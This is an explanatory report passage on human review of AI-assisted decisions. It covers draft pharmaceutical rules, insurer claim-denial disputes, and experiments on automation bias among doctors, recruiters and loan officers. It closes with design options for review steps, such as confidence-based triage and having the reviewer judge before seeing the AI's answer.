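PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from an international network of medicines inspectorates, would add rules for AI in manufacturing. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI, including large language models, should not be used for these purposes. In less critical work, qualified and trained staff would be responsible for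 checking that the output suits its purpose.

Unlike other rules, the draft explicitly addresses companies that want to test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Such a company should describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It should also keep records, and depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. Under the draft, a human check can therefore replace part of the model testing only if the company monitors how well the operator checks the outputs. Neither Article 26(2) nor the two state laws require this monitoring.

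Such records would help a Qualified Person justify relying on an AI-assisted inspection. A procedure stating that an operator looks at every tablet the camera rejects would be much weaker evidence.

The ban on generative AI in critical uses may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page reports that responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing it, and the agency held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its questions for experts included how much human oversight would still be necessary and whether no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. Annex 22 is still a draft, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

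### nH Predict and the medical director

A qualified person can sign a decision that someone or something else has effectively made. The best-known dispute about this concerns nH Predict, software from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020. The software estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital by comparing details such as diagnosis, age and physical function with the records of millions of earlier patients.

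*Denied by AI* (2023), by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, describes an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Software used by her insurer estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she could not yet dress herself. A judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for the care.

The patients in these reports had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the federal programme for older people. Federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a plan's medical denials before the plan issues them. UnitedHealth's denials therefore went through medical directors, but case managers followed the patients' progress before that. Ross and Herman reported in November 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that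 managers had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's estimate, and later within 1%. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Across a caseload, individual stays can vary more, but shorter stays must offset the longer ones.

If the reporting is right, the person who signed was not the person who had to meet the target. Even a medical director who judged each file honestly could be relying on files that colleagues had prepared under pressure to match the estimate. The director would also never review the cases of patients whose case managers had persuaded a nursing home to discharge them on the predicted day.

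UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that physician medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used the software in place of doctors' judgment and knew it was often wrong, a claim that relies heavily on successful appeals. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and the judge could examine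 whether it had kept that promise without having to rewrite Medicare's rules.

That ruling moved the case to the exchange of evidence. It did not find that the software had decided anyone's claim, and the targets, though reported in detail, remain unproven. A Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but it can't show how much the software contributed or how many denials were wrong.

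### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The Cigna case involves a much simpler system, called PXDX. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. PXDX compares the code for a test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they don't match, the claim goes on a list for denial, and a doctor signs off on it.

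According to internal records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director handled roughly 60,000 denials in a month, which would have left her less than ten seconds per claim even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors there clicked and submitted fifty denials at a time without opening the patients' files.

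Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX is a simple sorting tool without AI, that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. These points answer part of the criticism. If a test is never covered for a particular diagnosis, a doctor who read the chart would add little to a comparison of the codes. But a code can be wrong, or the chart can contain a second diagnosis that justifies the test, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot notice either.

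The patients' lawsuit in California, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, also depends on what the insurer promised. The health plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. He considered it plausible, on the facts alleged, that approving an algorithm's denials in batches broke that promise. As in Minnesota, the court decided only whether the patients had a case to argue, not whether Cigna's doctors had worked as the reporters described.

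A doctor who does read the files may be penalised for it. In April 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who said she found mistakes in files nurses had prepared and that her managers threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna replied that it does not allow medical directors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews. Day had the licence, training and formal authority that the state laws require, but by her account she lacked what Article 26(2) calls support.

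Arizona's law would probably prohibit batch denials of this kind, because the medical director now has to review each one individually. It would do less about nH Predict, because federal law largely keeps state coverage rules out of Medicare Advantage. A medical director who opens every file would also comply with the Arizona law, even if a target shaped the file's contents.

### Who gets the blame

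Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

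One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed and made the accident worse. Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because of automation. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on the operators' mistakes, and less attention went to the design that had made those mistakes likely.

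Applied to a loan or an insurance claim, her argument is that a signature may shift responsibility to the person who signs without giving that person control. The bank chooses the model, the cut-off, the screen and the number of cases per hour, which leaves the officer to choose only whether to click "confirm". If the bank then answers a complaint by saying that a trained officer approved the refusal, his signature has protected the bank more than it has protected Anna Berg.

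The insurance cases fit this only partly. UnitedHealth points to its medical directors, but the families sued the company, and California's penalties also fall on the insurer. Blame is more likely to fall on an individual when a professional body or court can act against them directly, as when judges fine lawyers for filing invented citations. Those lawyers had plenty of control, though, since they could have looked up the cases. Elish's argument is strongest for a reviewer who lacked the time or documents to find the error, and it doesn't excuse someone who had both and didn't look.

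Sometimes the person overseeing a system and the company that employs them are both at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

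### Whether a name makes people look

The argument for naming a reviewer is that an anonymous one has little reason to look beyond the AI's output. If three departments handle a refusal, each can assume that another checked it. A doctor whose name and direct number are on the letter can expect a call from an annoyed colleague, and a Qualified Person can expect an inspector to open the register. A named reviewer can also push back against the employer, because "I can't sign this yet" carries more weight when the law requires the signature and makes the signatory personally answerable.

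Experiments support this, but the benefit depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Having to justify other parts of the task, such as response time, did not produce the same benefit.

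The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling the pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, this was a correlation in a small group, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible.

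Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think more carefully when they know, before deciding, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has views they don't know. When they do know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

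Fear of liability can also lead a reviewer to agree with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following it than for rejecting it. The cases were hypothetical, with no real jury, but a doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to agree with the system even when the patient's chart supports a different decision.

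Naming a reviewer therefore helps most when the reviewer is accountable for being right. An insurer also holds its staff accountable when it measures their cases per hour or days of deviation from an estimate, and they have good reason to care more about those numbers than about a signature nobody is likely to question.

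## What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them AI advice that the researchers know is wrong. In most of these experiments, people let many errors through, but the share varies widely with the task. In one simulation, family doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages an AI had drafted for their patients. In a trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue, pathologists hardly ever gave up a correct diagnosis because the software showed a wrong one.

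The experiments also differ in the kind of error the AI makes. In the medical experiments, it usually gets a fact or a diagnosis wrong, which a doctor could notice from that case alone. In the hiring and lending experiments, it favours one group of applicants over another, and each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions in games for small sums, but the applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public. These people had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. They had also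 received a small loan that tripled in value, and could pay back as much or as little as they liked.

Each professional then chose between two applicants in each of twelve rounds. The screen showed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, or if the person they lent to had paid back more.

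About a third of the participants decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. Most participants would have earned more money by always following the AI's recommendation.

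The AI's advice had a weak influence, but it still affected who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Human review did not prevent the discrimination, even though the reviewers knew about the risk.

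Although the generic AI gave discriminatory advice, its lending predictions were more accurate than the fair AI's, at 91.7% compared with 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers kept no separate data for testing the models. The professionals earned money by picking good performers, so they had a reason to accept discriminatory advice, and real recruiters and loan officers may too. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

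Participants in an American experiment copied the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online volunteers screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for the next stage. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth clearly lacked the qualifications, so that the researchers could tell who wasn't paying attention.

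The volunteers chose candidates for the first job without AI. For the next three, they saw AI recommendations that the researchers had constructed with different amounts of racial bias. Without AI, volunteers chose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the two White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. With milder biases, based on tests of real language models, the volunteers' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's pattern of recommendations. In some cases, even volunteers who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices towards them.

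Some volunteers took an implicit association test before they saw any résumés. The test measured how quickly they paired racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. This is weak evidence for bias training, because although the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the 41 percentage points by which the most biased advice changed choices for well-paid jobs.

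### Imitation and insensitivity

The two experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible even though the European professionals largely ignored the AI and the American volunteers copied it. Imitation refers to how often reviewers follow the AI's advice. Insensitivity means that they follow good and bad advice equally often, which is possible whether they follow nearly all of the advice or hardly any.

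Suppose a reviewer follows correct outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. For yes-or-no decisions, the two rates from the loan example are then the detection rate, d = 1 − b, and the false override rate, f = 1 − a. If the reviewer is insensitive, a equals b, so d equals f. The review can then reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the outputs are wrong, and nobody would use a system that is wrong that often.

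For example, suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all leaves ten errors. A reviewer who overrides one in ten, regardless of whether they are right, looks more independent but on average corrects one error and introduces nine, leaving 18.

The result can be different for discrimination, because a reviewer who ignores most of the advice also ignores most of the bias in it and relies on personal preferences instead. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reviewer. In the European experiment, German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italians, and these preferences influenced their decisions as much with an AI as without one.

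Several differences between the experiments could explain why the volunteers imitated the AI and the professionals did not. The most likely explanation is that the four qualified candidates in the American experiment were equally good by design, so a volunteer with four minutes and no reason to prefer one of them lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion. The European applicants differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had stated which of these they cared about before they saw any advice. The professionals also earned more for good choices, while the volunteers received a flat payment. Finally, the professionals had heard about the AI's bias, whereas the volunteers thought the study was about efficiency and whether AI and people make similar choices.

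Professional experience may also have contributed, although volunteers in the American experiment who had hired people before did no better than those who had not. Neither team varied all these conditions separately, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

A careful reviewer could also have missed the racial bias in the American experiment. If four candidates are equally good, a list with two White names is defensible. The discrimination appears only when somebody compares many lists, which a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time never does.

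### Real recruiters in Denmark

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks from recruiters' normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggests 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can review or skip these suggestions before searching the database by hand, and then contacts about 23 people on average. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters.

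Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's. A ratio of 0.7 means that a woman in the database was 70% as likely to be selected as a man.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions, all contacts | 0.854 |
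| – contacts taken from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, and that the combination was "more than the sum of its parts". The second claim is doubtful. Recruiters chose when to skip the AI's suggestions, often because of the industry or the difficulty of the job. The ratio also covers everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the vacancy. Women have much lower ratios in the metal trades than in nursing, for example, so if recruiters skipped the suggestions more often for metalworking jobs, that would be enough to make working alone look less fair. The difference is also small, at 0.041 based on the averages, although the paper's text gives 0.063.

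A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the AI's top choices had a ratio of 0.710 and the recruiters' picks from the suggestions had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters removed part of the imbalance. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not, but that would have been difficult with names and photos hidden. Perhaps the recruiters judged suitability better than the software, which may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

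Unlike the American volunteers, the recruiters could search for candidates whom the AI had left out and compare its suggestions with the whole database. Their lists also became more balanced as they looked more closely. When they worked without the suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates they saw in the results to 0.813 among those they contacted. Jobindex does not receive information on whether the companies hired any of these people.

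### Loan officers and credit models

Comparable figures are hard to find for loan officers who may override a credit model, perhaps because many officers have little opportunity to do so. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes German banks that sort applications into green, yellow and red. The system approves green cases and rejects red ones. Only yellow cases, where the result is unclear, go to a risk analyst who can depart from the recommendation. The staff who talk to customers have no authority over green or red cases.

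This saves time, but it sends people to the cases where the system's result is uncertain, and the system may be wrong in others. The false default in Anna Berg's file could easily turn her application red. At such a bank, no analyst would compare the default with her bank statement unless someone at the front desk asked for an exception. Such exceptions do happen. One adviser told the researchers he would never have expected parents on parental leave to get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

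Some evidence suggests that lenders can improve on a model when they are allowed to adjust its recommendations. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta describe a field experiment on a commercial credit platform that gave some lenders a slider for doing this. They concluded that this discretion added value. A lender may know things about a customer that the model doesn't. But better overall results don't show how many wrong recommendations the lenders noticed, or how many correct ones they made worse.

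Loan officers who can't override a score may change the data that goes into it. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl found this in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), a study of a bank that decided on loans by score and rewarded its officers for the volume they lent. When an application fell just short of the cut-off, officers tended to enter it again with different information until it passed, so on paper they agreed with every recommendation. Loans that needed more attempts defaulted more often, so the officers were probably not just correcting typing errors.

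### Wrong advice to doctors

The patient-message simulation is the closest to everyday office work. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of these on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Nevertheless, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

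Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). They missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, so some must have edited a draft and left the error in it. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would be misled. The simulation can't show whether the AI made the messages worse overall, because no doctors wrote replies from scratch for comparison.

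*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a clearer comparison. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to recognise them.

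Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

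The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If its doctors did as well on those as the first group did, they got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That figure isn't the share of errors they caught, because some of the correct answers probably came from doctors who never read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all.

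Twenty hours of training did not prevent the loss, although the doctors might have done worse without it. A follow-up trial in 2026 by Sheikh, Alizai and others tested whether a small behavioural prompt would help.

Both groups in the first trial used AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. An earlier American experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included this comparison. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the cause of acute breathing failure from descriptions of patients. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older.

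Some of the clinicians also saw images that highlighted what the model had relied on. These could in principle have revealed that the biased model used irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did not remove the harm, as *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of language models as medical second opinions, also notes. AI can both help and mislead the same group of doctors, as another recent experiment reports in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

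The largest effect appeared in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw each image with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

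When the AI's suggestion was correct, all groups of radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25%, and the most experienced in 46%. Part of the drop may be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to rate. But that would not explain why the least experienced group, which did almost as well as the others when the suggestions were correct, did so much worse when they were wrong.

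### Why some reviewers catch the error

The best-known case of people noticing that a system was wrong involves child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a model has given them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, which produced wrong scores without the workers' knowledge.

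Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They could see that the score didn't fit without finding the fault in the software, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history to form their own view of the risk.

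They still followed some of the wrong scores, and the study covers one county and a fairly simple model. But these were real decisions, and the errors arose by accident. A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) had a similar result. It found that workers in Allegheny reduced the gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated to 9%, from the 20% that the model alone would have produced.

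Independent information helps only if the reviewer can compare it with the output. This is comparatively easy with dictated notes, because a wrong word is visible on the page and often makes no sense in its sentence. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find. Some of the errors in the patient messages were also omissions, and the drafts were fluent, so nothing in the wording looked odd.

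Expertise helps most when it allows a reviewer to reach a conclusion without the AI. The pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) examined the tissue images themselves. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations that met the researchers' strict definition of harm. These figures come from the software's developers, who stood to benefit from a reassuring result. The count of 12 also excludes any wrong answer that a pathologist would have given without the AI.

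Other pathology experts did less well at estimating by eye what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the AI's advice led them to move their estimate across an important threshold, 25%, in 67 of 560 assessments. These changes corrected 29 wrong estimates but made 38 right ones wrong. An expert who is unsure whether the answer is 20% or 30% has little basis for rejecting the AI's figure.

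The two pathology studies differ more than their percentages do. The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, so wrong suggestions must have misled the experts more than 7% of the time.

Experience can also make reviewers careless. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a higher-quality one. He calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If an AI is usually right, experts may stop using the knowledge they need to catch its errors.

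The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgments for wrong ones roughly 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. Reviewers also need time simply to read. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*. At that speed, the loan officer's forty remaining cases would take three hours.

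### From the experiments to the workplace

Most of these results come from artificial tasks, so they could understate or overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real work. Doctors may take less care when answering an invented patient, because a mistake can't harm anyone. But participants often suspect that a study contains a trap, and those in the patient-message simulation had no patients waiting, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

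Studies of volunteers who are not professionals are the weakest evidence of how professional reviewers behave. The American résumé experiment shows how strongly a recommendation can influence people who have no stake in the result, and many companies do leave first screening to junior staff in a hurry. But the volunteers did not have to work with the people they chose and would never learn how the hires turned out. Wilson and colleagues also removed the 345 of 2,300 trials in which a volunteer picked the unqualified candidate, so their figures describe people who were paying at least some attention, which may not be true of a tired recruiter.

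*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live hospital pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they did use before sending them. This is more encouraging than the simulation, in which every message came with a draft and doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. But some doctors in the simulation edited a draft and still missed the error, so the high editing rate in the pilots is a poor guide to how many errors reach patients.

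The planted errors were also much more frequent than they would be in a system that a hospital or bank would want. They appeared in half of the diagnostic cases for the doctors given flawed advice, in 30% of the 40 test mammograms and in 22% of the patient messages. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), observers searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing AI outputs works in a similar way, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors in a simulation could catch a smaller share at work, where hundreds of correct outputs may come between errors.

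## How the review step can be designed to catch more errors

Banks, hospitals and employers can choose which cases a reviewer opens, what appears on the screen first, how much time each case gets and whether a colleague also checks it, even though they can't choose how often their systems make mistakes. Many of these choices affect both the detection rate and the false override rate. For example, a design that makes reviewers more sceptical can raise both.

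### Which cases reach a person

A loan officer who reviews every case has the best chance of finding errors, but this costs the most. The bank can save money by having the officer review only a random sample, or only the cases in which the model's confidence is low.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The officer catches 60% of the errors he reviews and spends five minutes on each case. The model marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 60 of the 100 errors.

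| Cases the officer reviews | Errors that reach him | Errors he catches | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 83 minutes |
| A random 200 | 20 | 12 | 83 minutes |
| The 200 unsure cases | 60 | 36 | 28 minutes |

The low-confidence cases are the best use of his time, but the other 40 errors are in cases he never sees. A model calculates its confidence from the same data as its output. The unpaid telephone bill in Anna Berg's file looks like any other default, so it lowers her score without lowering the model's confidence. The German banks that send only their yellow cases to an analyst have this problem.

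A random sample catches few errors, but it includes confident errors in proportion to how often they occur, so the bank at least learns that they exist. The bank could therefore review all the unsure cases and a random 100 of the other 800. Those 100 would contain about five of the 40 confident errors. Cases that nobody opens remain automated decisions under EU and UK law.

The threshold for "unsure" also needs maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The data there differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

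### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides the best evidence on letting AI decide how much human attention a case gets. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or an arbiter may settle the result. European guidelines recommend this double reading, but several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it easily, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

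In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44%.

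The main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers that then appeared before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both methods wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy women.

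These are very good results, but finding harmless tumours also raises the detection rate, and Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The AI was also used both to remove a reader and to help with detection. Removing a reader is very unlikely to have increased detection, so the gain probably came from the AI's help or from closer attention to mammograms with high scores. A Korean study called AI-STREAM supports the first explanation. Each mammogram had one reader, with or without AI, and AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

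Norwegian data show that interval cancers could be a source of confident errors. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update improved scores mainly for cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. A second reader would not have found all of those cancers, because some were probably not visible yet.

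England's NHS is testing whether most mammograms need only one specialist, in a trial due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. A specialist will still look at every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

### What the reviewer sees first

Most systems show the AI's answer together with the case. This is quick, but the reviewer then examines the evidence already knowing the AI's answer. The alternatives are to make the reviewer record a judgment first, or to show the AI's answer only if it differs from the reviewer's.

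Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the first alternative in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. These radiologists were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

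Judging first therefore made the radiologists more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That independence helps if the reviewer has information the model lacks, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did, but it could lead to more errors if the model is nearly always right and the reviewer has only the same data.

Germany's PRAIM study used a form of withheld advice. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This was not a randomised trial, and radiologists chose when to use the software, but the mechanism is plausible because radiologists make their first judgment before seeing a warning, and the alert is rare enough to get their attention.

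In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could then send the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this was superior to ordinary double reading.

Withholding the AI's advice means the reviewer has to do the whole job without it. Screening programmes already pay radiologists to do this. A bank that bought a scoring system to save its officers' time would lose most of that saving by withholding every score, so it might withhold scores only for large loans or for a random share of applications.

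### Scores, reasons and links to evidence

A score by itself gives the reviewer almost nothing to check, but adding reasons often doesn't help people reject wrong advice.

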